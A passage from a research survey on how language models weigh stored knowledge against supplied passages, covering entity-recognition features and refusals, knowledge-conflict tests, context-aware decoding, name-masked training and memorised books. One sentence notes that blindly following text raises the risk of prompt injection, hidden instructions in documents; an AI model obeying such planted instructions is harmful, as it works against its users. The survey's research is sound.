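For the second step, they asked whether recalling Stevie Wonder helps the model use what it has learned about his mother. They compared the model's probabilities for the next word after the two-step prompt, *p*₂, with those after the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", *p*₁:

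> consistency = −½ H(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½ H(*p*₁, *p*₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when one set of probabilities predicts the other badly, so higher consistency means more similar answers. Yang and colleagues shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increases recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether consistency rose. By chance, it would again rise half the time.

| Best layer, per cent of prompts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
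|---|---|---|---|
| Step one: more recall than with another song | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| Step one: more recall than with another relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Step two: more recall makes the answers more similar | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models recalled the middle entity more often but were no better at using it. For the smallest model, both steps succeeded together in up to 46 per cent of prompts when the song changed, and in 38 per cent when the relation changed. For the largest model, the second figure rose to 43 per cent.

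Yang and colleagues compare these joint figures with a chance level of 25 per cent, which makes them look stronger than they are. If the two steps were independent and succeeded 71 and 64 per cent of the time, both would succeed in about 45 per cent of prompts, almost exactly the observed 46. The results are good evidence for each step, especially the first, but poor evidence that the steps form a chain.

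The results were much stronger for some types of question. When the prompt asked for the national anthem of a country identified only by its president, both steps succeeded in at least 66 per cent of prompts at every model size. According to the paper's abstract, models used the two-step route in more than 80 per cent of prompts for the strongest types, but the threshold for the combined result was 64 per cent, or 80 per cent of 80 per cent. Up to 12 of the 52 types passed that threshold.

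These figures measure how often a change went in a given direction, however small the change, not how often the model answered correctly. They also track only one possible route. Yang and colleagues point out that their measure would miss cases where the model recalls the entity in one layer and uses it in another. Even so, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* summarises earlier studies that also found models retrieving the middle entity but often failing to use it in later layers.

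Other experiments measure only models' answers, not their internal workings. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, so that the models could not have seen the combined answer before. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Newer models do better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports tests with questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step ones correctly, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

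### Features for known and unknown names

A famous name calls up facts and also affects whether a model tries to answer at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of the open model Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then split the hidden state at the end of each name into features and looked for features that were active on only one group.

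The researchers found some features that worked across all four kinds of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers. The researchers also checked 283 songs released after the models' training, and the features for unknown entities were more often active on those.

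Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model, in the version trained for conversation, decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer after this change. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

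The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Some parts of its attention mechanism copy information from a name to the place where the model produces the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, those parts attended less to the name, even when the name was famous.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversation, features that lead to "I apologize" and a refusal are active by default. A name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activates features that suppress them, while an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves them active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline to name Jordan's sport. The changes also had to be large compared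 with normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can respond to a recognised name as if the model had the answer, even when it does not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which he did not write. The "known" features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any suppression, it declined the same question about Lindsey's co-author Josh Batson, who is less famous than Karpathy.

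This makes substitution tests harder to interpret. Replacing a famous name with an invented one removes the stored facts, but it may also make the model more likely to decline, even if the text contains the answer. A researcher who counts refusals as wrong answers could mistake this tendency for lost knowledge, so it is better to count refusals separately.

### Specific answers about unfamiliar people

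A careful person who is unsure about a name can give a vague answer instead of declining to answer. Someone who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might answer "Australia" instead of naming a state. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether models do this. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public, and replaced real names with invented ones of a similar kind. In a sample of the names they checked, the real ones usually occurred many times in the training text and the invented ones rarely or never.

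A simple classifier could distinguish real names from invented ones using the model's hidden state. For models with more than two billion parameters, it rated a randomly chosen real name as more likely to be real than a randomly chosen invented one over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another classifier, using the hidden state just before the answer, could predict whether the answer would be specific or general.

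However, the models overwhelmingly preferred specific answers for both real and invented people, even when the researchers offered a correct general one. A detailed answer is therefore not evidence that a model recognised the name.

The Pythia models' lack of conversational training probably matters here. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly when Lindsey and colleagues had it continue a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport instead of answering a question. It wrote "Pickleball". Ferrando and colleagues found their features in a version of Gemma without conversational training, and the same features controlled refusals in the version that had it. Models apparently first learn to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training teaches them to decline when a name is unfamiliar.

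## Passages that contradict what the model has learned

In most of the cases so far, the model filled a gap in the text. A passage can also contradict what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a factual question follows the sentence "The capital of France is London."

A passage and what a model has learned normally agree, so a conflict between them is useful for testing which one the model relies on. Suppose a model is given a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and is then asked whom the country fought in the First World War. The answer "Germany" could come from the passage or from what the model had already learned. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, changed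 "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again. The model still answered "Germany", so it must have relied on what it had already learned.

### How the passages were edited

Longpre and colleagues used two datasets that pair questions with passages. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, and NewsQA contains questions about news articles. A program kept only the questions whose answers were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. It then replaced each answer throughout its passage and changed the expected answer to match.

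They chose replacements in four ways. One passage describes the gates of heaven, guarded by Saint Peter.

| Replacement | New guardian | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer of the same type from the same collection | Mary Quant | An ordinary conflict |
| Random answer of a different type | The United Nations | A nonsensical conflict |
| Person with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | The effect of fame |
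| Another name for the same person | Simon Peter | A change of wording without a conflict |

The main experiments replaced the original answers with random ones of the same type. Human graders found the wording natural in 84 per cent of a sample of the edited passages, compared with 98 per cent of the originals. They picked out the intended answer in 82 per cent, compared with 91 per cent of the originals. Bad edits may therefore explain some of the model's wrong answers.

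Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a model that writes its answer freely, on questions from one of the collections. Each question came with a single passage found by a search program. For the test, they gave the model a passage that contained the answer, either in its original form or edited.

### The memorisation ratio

They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If a model wrongly answers "France" both before and after the edit, it has probably misread the passage or never learned the answer, so the edit shows nothing about its memory. But a correct first answer doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact, because it may have taken the answer from the passage.

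Each answer to an edited passage is then the original answer, the substitute or something else. With *p*_o for the share of original answers and *p*_s for the share of substitute answers:

> memorisation ratio = *p*_o / (*p*_o + *p*_s)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the original passages. After the edits, it gives the original answer to 16 of those 80, the substitute to 48 and a different answer to the remaining 16. Then *p*_o is 16/80 = 0.20 and *p*_s is 48/80 = 0.60, so the ratio is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

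The formula leaves out the other answers. A model that gave 5 original answers, 15 substitutes and 60 others would also have a ratio of 0.25, although it failed on most of the edited passages. The share of other answers should therefore appear next to the ratio.

T5 gave many answers that were scored as neither the original nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of them and found that nearly half did not appear in the passage. For example, when a passage was edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", T5 answered "the oiled bird". About a fifth of the 40 were the original or the substitute in different words, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which the strict scoring did not count as a match.

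The model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time, and the one trained on NewsQA up to 75 per cent. The ratio depended heavily on how familiar the questions were. For the Natural Questions model, it was 29.5 per cent on questions from its training set, 27.1 per cent on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5 per cent on new questions with new answers. Much of the memorisation in this experiment therefore came from the training questions, not from the general text T5 was trained on earlier.

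### Model size and the quality of the search

Longpre and colleagues compared versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. When the question or its answer appeared in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent in the smallest model to at least 50 per cent in the largest. The ratio also rose in the largest model on questions whose answers were not in the training set.

The ratio also depended on the search results used in training. It went up when the researchers trained the model on lower-ranked results, which contained the answer less often, probably because the model can only get a question right by remembering the answer when the passage doesn't contain it. When every training passage contained the answer, the model learned to take it from the passage, and the ratio fell.

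Models that can only mark words in the passage almost never give the original answer from memory, because the edit has removed it from the passage. But they can still misread the passage. On questions they had answered correctly before the edit, they marked something other than the substitute at least 15 per cent of the time.

### Several passages that disagree

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) repeated the test with a model that reads up to 100 passages at once. When they edited the answer in every passage, the memorisation ratio was 3.6 per cent on Natural Questions and 8.5 per cent on TriviaQA. A version trained and tested with one passage had ratios of 14.1 and 34.8 per cent.

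Their results suggest that the ratio is low mostly because of how the model was trained, and not simply because 100 edited passages outweigh its memory. When they trained the model with 100 passages and tested it with only one, the ratio was 1.5 per cent on Natural Questions and 13.3 per cent on TriviaQA. During training on Natural Questions, a single search result contained the answer 48.5 per cent of the time, and a set of 100 results did so 88.7 per cent of the time. The model trained with 100 passages could usually find the answer by reading, so memorising helped it less. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding about search quality, and it means that their high ratios apply only to models trained with one, often unhelpful, passage.

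Chen and colleagues then edited only some of the passages. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item contained the answer. When they edited a random half of these, the model gave the original answer 52 per cent of the time and the substitute 25 per cent. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59 and 15 per cent. They conclude that the model uses stored knowledge to break ties between passages.

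The random substitutes may also have contributed, because they made the edited passages less believable than the others. The preference for the original answer weakened when the alternative was more realistic, such as an answer from an outdated copy of Wikipedia. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had trouble with mixed evidence in *MemoReason*, when about half the entities in an encyclopedia article were new.

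The model's confidence was a weak sign of the disagreement. The probability the model assigned to the correct answer dropped in only about half of the Natural Questions items, whether Chen and colleagues had edited a quarter of the relevant passages or all of them.

A model can also have a low memorisation ratio without understanding what it read. In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the answer in place but changed the sentence around it, for example to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". A model asked when the Buffalo Bills last won their division should then no longer answer 1995. When every sentence containing the answer had been negated, the model still gave the old answer in 71 per cent of cases. It could have copied the answer from the passages, ignoring the word "not".

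### How models of 2025 and 2026 behave

The models in these two studies were small by current standards and trained for a single task. Today's much larger models usually follow the passage, although the rise in the ratio with size might have suggested that they would ignore it most of the time.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question followed a sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In a second version, the model first answered the question without the sentence, and the user then replied "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and asked again. In a third version, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt instructed the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

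| Per cent of answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence before the question | Model had already answered | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

These figures differ from memorisation ratios because Jeripity Venkata counted all the questions, including those the model could not answer. Without any document, GPT-5.5 got 62 per cent of them right and Claude 52 per cent, so for many questions the models had no correct answer for the false sentence to contradict. The one third of the questions that concern the most-viewed Wikipedia subjects are a better test. On those, Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.7 per cent of the time, and Llama 72.0 per cent.

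A subject's fame mattered more once the model had given its own answer. Claude then switched to the false answer for 95.3 per cent of the least-viewed subjects but 71.7 per cent of the most-viewed ones, and the figures for GPT-5.5 were almost the same. The words "New source disagrees" may have caused part of the resistance to switching, since they present the answer as disputed.

The instruction had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence every time when instructed to use only the document, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely followed it when instructed to use their own knowledge. These three could evidently recall many of the right answers but followed the sentence by default.

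Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that models had more difficulty with longer passages. They first asked each model the same question in several ways to find the answer it gave consistently. Then they supplied a passage that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For instance, a model might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. The plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity, and the implausible one to a dance party.

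When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 kept its earlier answer 89.2 per cent of the time with the agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent with the implausible one and 33.7 per cent with the plausible one. GPT-5.5 did much better under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test, but the tests differ in more than the model. Sun and colleagues used questions with more than one acceptable answer, and their plausible passages were real texts supporting another of those answers. Jeripity Venkata used a bare sentence with a randomly chosen wrong name. A model may therefore keep its answer about a settled fact when a bare assertion contradicts it, but change its answer to a question with more than one acceptable answer when a plausible document supports another.

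GPT-5.2 also had trouble when Sun and colleagues told it to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. So recent models do not always follow the text, even when explicitly told to.

### When it is reasonable to reject a passage

As with the text that describes the earth as flat, answering "Germany" is an error only if the user wants to know what the passage states. A historian who read that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917 would suspect a mistake in the document, and it seems reasonable for a model to treat the statement as a likely mistake too.

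Longpre and colleagues note that a model may have good reason to doubt a passage when the replacement is nonsensical. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions like those in its training. Some of the false sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected are similar. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived around 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. The scoring does not distinguish between a model that refuses to believe this sentence and one that fails to read it.

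A model that rejects passages contradicting what it has learned can reject true ones, because its knowledge may be out of date. For example, a document that names a newly appointed chief executive contradicts what the model learned about the previous one. The Assyrian king can be doubted because he is implausible, but plausibility doesn't help the model choose between two chief executives whose names are both believable.

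Adding "according to the passage" to a test question makes it clear that the answer should come from the passage. Without those words, the test also measures whether the model treats the question as being about the passage or about the world.

An automatic grader can also use its own knowledge instead of the passage, which can make a model look less faithful to the text than it is. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends honey with vinegar, sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. A model was asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the expected answer was yes. The model answered from the passage and repeated its advice, but GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was harmful. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90).

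### Training on edited passages

When the user does want the model to follow the passage, one solution is to train it on passages that contradict what it has learned. Longpre and colleagues took the training questions whose passage contained the answer, replaced the answer with a random one of the same type, and added these copies to the training set. The copies amounted to a quarter of the original set. A model that gives the original answer is always wrong on the copies, so it has to learn to use the passage.

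| Questions | Memorisation ratio, before → after | Per cent correct on unedited passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New questions, familiar answers | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, new answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The ratio fell almost to zero. Accuracy on unedited passages dropped for the training questions, where memory had been helping, but rose for all the others. The largest gain was on new questions with new answers, where the ratio had been low from the start. So the training probably improved the model's reading in general, as well as stopping it from repeating old answers.

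*Faithfulness-QA* offers 99,094 edited examples for this kind of training, drawn from SQuAD and TriviaQA. Its replacements match the original answers in type, but the edited text can still be nonsensical. In a passage about the actor David Soul, "Chicago" became "Amritsar", so the passage now gives his birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". The automatic checks confirm that the new name is present and the old one is gone, but not that the sentence makes sense.

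Training on such examples teaches a model to accept statements that a careful reader would question. This is acceptable in a system that only extracts information from trusted documents, but in a general assistant it could make false web pages more persuasive. Sun and colleagues warn that blindly following the text also increases the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document.

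### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding changes how a model chooses its words and needs no further training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Given this document and asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, LLaMA answered "Two", which had been true until the end of 2022.

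The method runs the model twice for each new word, once with the document and once with only the question. It then favours words that the document makes more probable:

> adjusted probability ∝ P(word | document, question) × [P(word | document, question) / P(word | question)]^α

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. α controls the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model writes as usual. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for passages that contradict stored knowledge. Cao and colleagues compared the same two kinds of probability to check names in finished summaries, whereas this method uses them while the model is writing.

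Here is the calculation with invented probabilities and α = 1, treating all other words as one:

| Next word | Question only | With the document | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.155 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.795 |
| Any other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

Even with the document, "Two" is more probable than "Three". But the document made "Three" four times as probable as before and "Two" less probable, so the adjusted choice is "Three".

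Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages edited with Longpre and colleagues' procedure. It raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's share of substitute answers from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. The larger version of FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent, because it already followed most of the passages. Its score on the unedited questions fell from 85.5 to 82.5. Most current models are also trained to follow instructions, so they probably have less to gain than the original LLaMA.

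The method can also remove unstated details from summaries. When summarising an article about the death of an Irish actor called Lally, the usual method named him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, but neither detail was in the article. With the adjustment, the summary gave only his surname and named two programmes that the article mentions.

The weakness of context-aware decoding is that it favors a change in probability even when the model's original answer was right. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore in the Harry Potter films after the first actor died. Llama and similar models can answer "Michael Gambon" without the passage, which also named him. With context-aware decoding, the answer became "Richard Harris", the actor who had died.

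For an invented example, suppose the right name has a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.80 with it, while a wrong name rises from 0.001 to 0.05. With α = 1, the right name scores 0.80² / 0.90 = 0.71 before rescaling, and the wrong one scores 0.05² / 0.001 = 2.5. The wrong name scores higher even though the model gave it a low probability both with and without the passage.

Tao and Agrawal's program decides at each word whether to use the passage. If the two sets of probabilities are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the program uses the probabilities without it. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the passage, the program uses the probabilities with it. It applies the contrast only when neither condition holds, which happened for 1 to 2 per cent of words. On 900 selected questions, the method raised accuracy by 26 to 42 points over ordinary context-aware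 decoding, depending on the model.

The method suits those questions because the model could already answer many of them with high confidence. On 100 misleading passages that were not selected this way, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50 per cent correctly without the passage, 29 per cent with it and 31 per cent with the new method. The new method therefore gives little protection once a passage has changed the model's answer. Both forms of decoding need the model's full word probabilities, so users can't apply them to commercial models that return only the finished text.

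Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can instead directly adjust whether it favours the passage or its stored knowledge. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction in the hidden state that controls this preference. They identified the direction using simple factual conflicts, but pushing the hidden state along it also helped models use retrieved documents and follow rules given in the prompt. The method worked in four families of models.

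### Models trained without names

*Knowledgeless Language Models*, from July 2026, removes much of the conflict by preventing the model from learning facts about names. Before training, a program replaces the names of people, places, organisations, products, events and similar things with labels made up of a type and a code, so "Barack Obama was born in" becomes "Person74 was born in". A name keeps the same label throughout a document but not across documents, so the model can follow a person through an article without collecting facts about them from many articles. Dates and numbers stay because a sentence's meaning often depends on them.

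The masking is incomplete. The program misses 10 to 13 per cent of the names, gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different labels, and leaves in descriptions such as "the 44th President". When someone uses the finished model, the program masks the question and passage in the same way, then puts the real names back into the answer.

The researchers compared each masked model with an otherwise identical one trained with names, after both had practised on the training questions of each benchmark. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. These are the results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion words and parts of words, the largest amount in the study:

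| Test | Trained with names | Trained with masked names |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions without the passage, per cent correct | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD questions with the passage, per cent correct | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions with search results | 37.2 | 47.1 |
| TriviaQA with search results | 54.6 | 65.2 |
| FEVER, a fact-checking test, with search results | 80.8 | 85.9 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.076 |

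Recall without a passage almost disappeared. Much of this drop follows from the design, since no model could recall where "Person74" was born. But recall was just as low in a smaller experiment that kept the real names in the questions, which suggests that the model had learned few facts about the people named.

With a passage, the masked model did better on all these tests. The paper's headline gain in scores, up to 20 to 25 per cent, applies to the two question-answering sets with search results. On FEVER, the gain was only about 6 per cent.

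A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about a quarter smaller in the masked model. That model also still declined to answer more often than the model trained with names when the passage was cut short or contained misleading sentences. Misleading sentences lowered its accuracy from 92.0 to 82.6 per cent, and lowered the other model's from 91.2 to 78.5 per cent.

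The labels themselves seem to matter. Replacing the names in the training text with other real names of the same type raised the score on Natural Questions with search results by only 2.4 points, compared with 9.2 points for masking with the same amount of training. Masking is also much less effective when it starts late. Masking names in further training of a model that had already learned them reduced its recall only from 34.1 to 28.5 per cent, but masking from the beginning reduced it to 2.9 per cent.

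*Knowledgeless Language Models* does not include a test like that of Longpre and colleagues, which replaces the answer in the passage. For names, such a test would be almost trivial. The program would turn both "Germany" and "Taiwan" into a label for a country, so the passage would not contradict anything the model had learned, and the restored answer would be whichever name was in the passage. For the same reason, the model could not detect that Shamshi-Adad I is an unlikely father for Rand Paul without another source to check the passage against. It is also unknown whether the gains would persist in models as large as current ones, which learn from trillions of words.

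## Novels, detective stories and drama scenes with renamed characters

A model may have stored facts about a famous novel, such as who the murderer is, as well as long stretches of its text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for stored text from 200 books. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote out almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words.

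They measured this by moving through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they took 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

> P(next 50 tokens) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Such products are usually tiny. Even if every token had a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of the whole passage would be only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the product was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires about 87 per cent per token. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, but most of the models had not memorised most of the books.

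A model can also learn a book's title, characters and plot without being able to reproduce its text. A test that checks only for copied passages would miss this knowledge, which can affect the model's answers about the book as much as memorized passages can.

### Guessing a hidden name

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used a fill-in-the-blank exercise called a name cloze to test whether models know particular books. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one person's name and no other names, hid the name, and told the model to guess it. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo" for a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* in which someone goes to the farm with his family to plant yams after heavy rain.

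A reader who doesn't know the book has very few clues. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the collection, would have been right 0.6 per cent of the time.

The researchers used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction.

| Per cent of hidden names guessed | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
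| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98 | 82 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76 | 43 |
| *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* | 72 | 11 |
| *1984* | 57 | 30 |
| Average for novels published before 1923 | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| Average for later science fiction and fantasy | 23.5 | 10.8 |
| Average for later mystery and crime | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Average for English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0 | 0.9 |

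GPT-4 tended to score higher on books with more copies online. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between its score and the number of Google results for short extracts was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. For later books it was 0.37. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both GPT-4's score and the number of copies online.

An accidental discovery supports the test. BERT scored close to zero on all of GPT-4's highest-scoring books except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13 per cent of the names right. The researchers then searched BookCorpus, one of BERT's training collections, and found the novel there. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has learned about a book, though not that it has stored the exact passage. GPT-4 might have inferred "Okonkwo" from the yams, because *Things Fall Apart* is a well-known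 novel about a yam farmer.

### Wrong guesses from famous books

When GPT-4 and ChatGPT guessed wrongly, they often gave the name of a character from a book they knew well. To measure this, Chang and colleagues collected names typical of the tenth of books that GPT-4 knew best, and an equal number typical of the tenth it knew least. They then examined the wrong answers for the remaining books:

> o = log [ P(name from the best-known books | wrong answer) / P(name from the least-known books | wrong answer) ]

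If the models had favoured neither group, *o* would be zero. It was 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, this means both models gave names from the best-known books nearly four times as often as names from the least-known ones.

Chang and colleagues conclude that information from memorised books "bleeds out into other narrative contexts". If so, a model continuing an unfamiliar story could give its hero a name from a famous one. But common names could explain part of the difference. The best-known books include *Emma* and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and a model that guessed common English names would often produce "Emma" or "Tom". The researchers checked that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but that check does not correct for how common the names are.

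### Translated and shuffled passages

A model can recognise a book even in a language in which it has never seen that book. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) matched passages from 20 English novels with published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Sesotho, Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no existing translation of these books.

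GPT-4o named the title and author for 92.3 per cent of the English passages, 83.4 per cent of the published translations and 69.4 per cent of the new translations. It guessed a hidden character name much less often, at 38.6, 19.7 and 6.3 per cent respectively. On novels from 2024, which the models had probably not seen in training, scores were close to zero.

Srivastava and colleagues also asked for the title and author after hiding the character's name. These are the averages for all the models:

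| Per cent of passages identified | Name visible | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 63.8 | 33.6 |
| Published translation | 47.2 | 13.3 |
| New translation | 36.5 | 6.7 |

Hiding the name in an English passage roughly halved recognition, and so did translating the passage into a new language but keeping the name. Doing both almost eliminated recognition. A substitution test that changes the names but keeps the wording may therefore leave many passages recognisable. The last row also depends on how well the models read languages such as Sesotho, so rewording a passage in English might hide its source less well than these figures suggest.

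Word order mattered less than names. When Srivastava and colleagues shuffled all the words in a passage, recognition fell by about 6 to 7 points for the published translations and 3 to 8 points for the new ones. The shuffled passages averaged only about 65 tokens, so a whole chapter would contain many more clues.

### Detective stories with new names

Detective stories suit a renaming test because they usually have one right answer. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini to name the culprit in out-of-copyright mysteries from Project Gutenberg. The stories are so well known that Gupta could look up most of the culprits in study guides such as CliffsNotes. The models had probably learned from both the stories and such guides.

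Gupta tested the models on the stories with their original names, with all the character names swapped, and with names from Harry Potter, Hollywood and Bollywood. Each model answered ten times, and Gupta scored its most frequent answer. Overall, GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 82.7 per cent and GPT-4o mini 74.1 per cent.

The paper's abstract and results section differ on whether famous names lowered accuracy more than the general name swap did. According to the abstract, accuracy fell with some replacements, "particularly those with wide recognition". In the results section, which describes the measurements themselves, Gupta reports that accuracy dropped when all the names were swapped, but dropped less with the Harry Potter, Hollywood and Bollywood names.

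Gupta suggests that models do better with names they know from training. There may be another explanation, depending on whether the characters exchanged names with one another or received new ones, which is unclear from the description. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity", the culprit is James Windibank. If he exchanges names with Miss Sutherland, a model that recalls "Windibank" will accuse the wrong person. If he is renamed Draco Malfoy, that name no longer matches anyone in the story, so recalling "Windibank" is less likely to mislead the model.

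A model can do well after renaming without solving the mystery, because detective stories usually end with the detective naming the culprit, and a model that reads to the end can often copy the answer. Gupta also tested only old, widely available stories, and so had no unfamiliar ones for measuring how much renaming by itself lowers accuracy.

### Guessing who speaks in a television scene

Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, compared different kinds of replacement names. They began with a recognition check, asking GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 to name the source of 200 excerpts from television series, films and novels. They then repeated the check with three kinds of new names:

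| Replacement | What Sheldon and Amy become |
|---|---|
| Placeholders | P0 and P1 |
| Names from the same culture | Andrew and Sally |
| Names from another culture | Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang |

Names from another culture reduced recognition the most in all three models, even more than placeholders did. Chinese names may make a model less likely to identify a scene as coming from an American comedy, whereas a placeholder gives no hint about where the story is set.

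Jiang and Ferraro then tested culturally different names on six tasks. The tasks use different scoring methods, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Score with original names → new names | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who speaks each line | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find all mentions of the same character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
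| Answer questions about scenes from *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Summarise an episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
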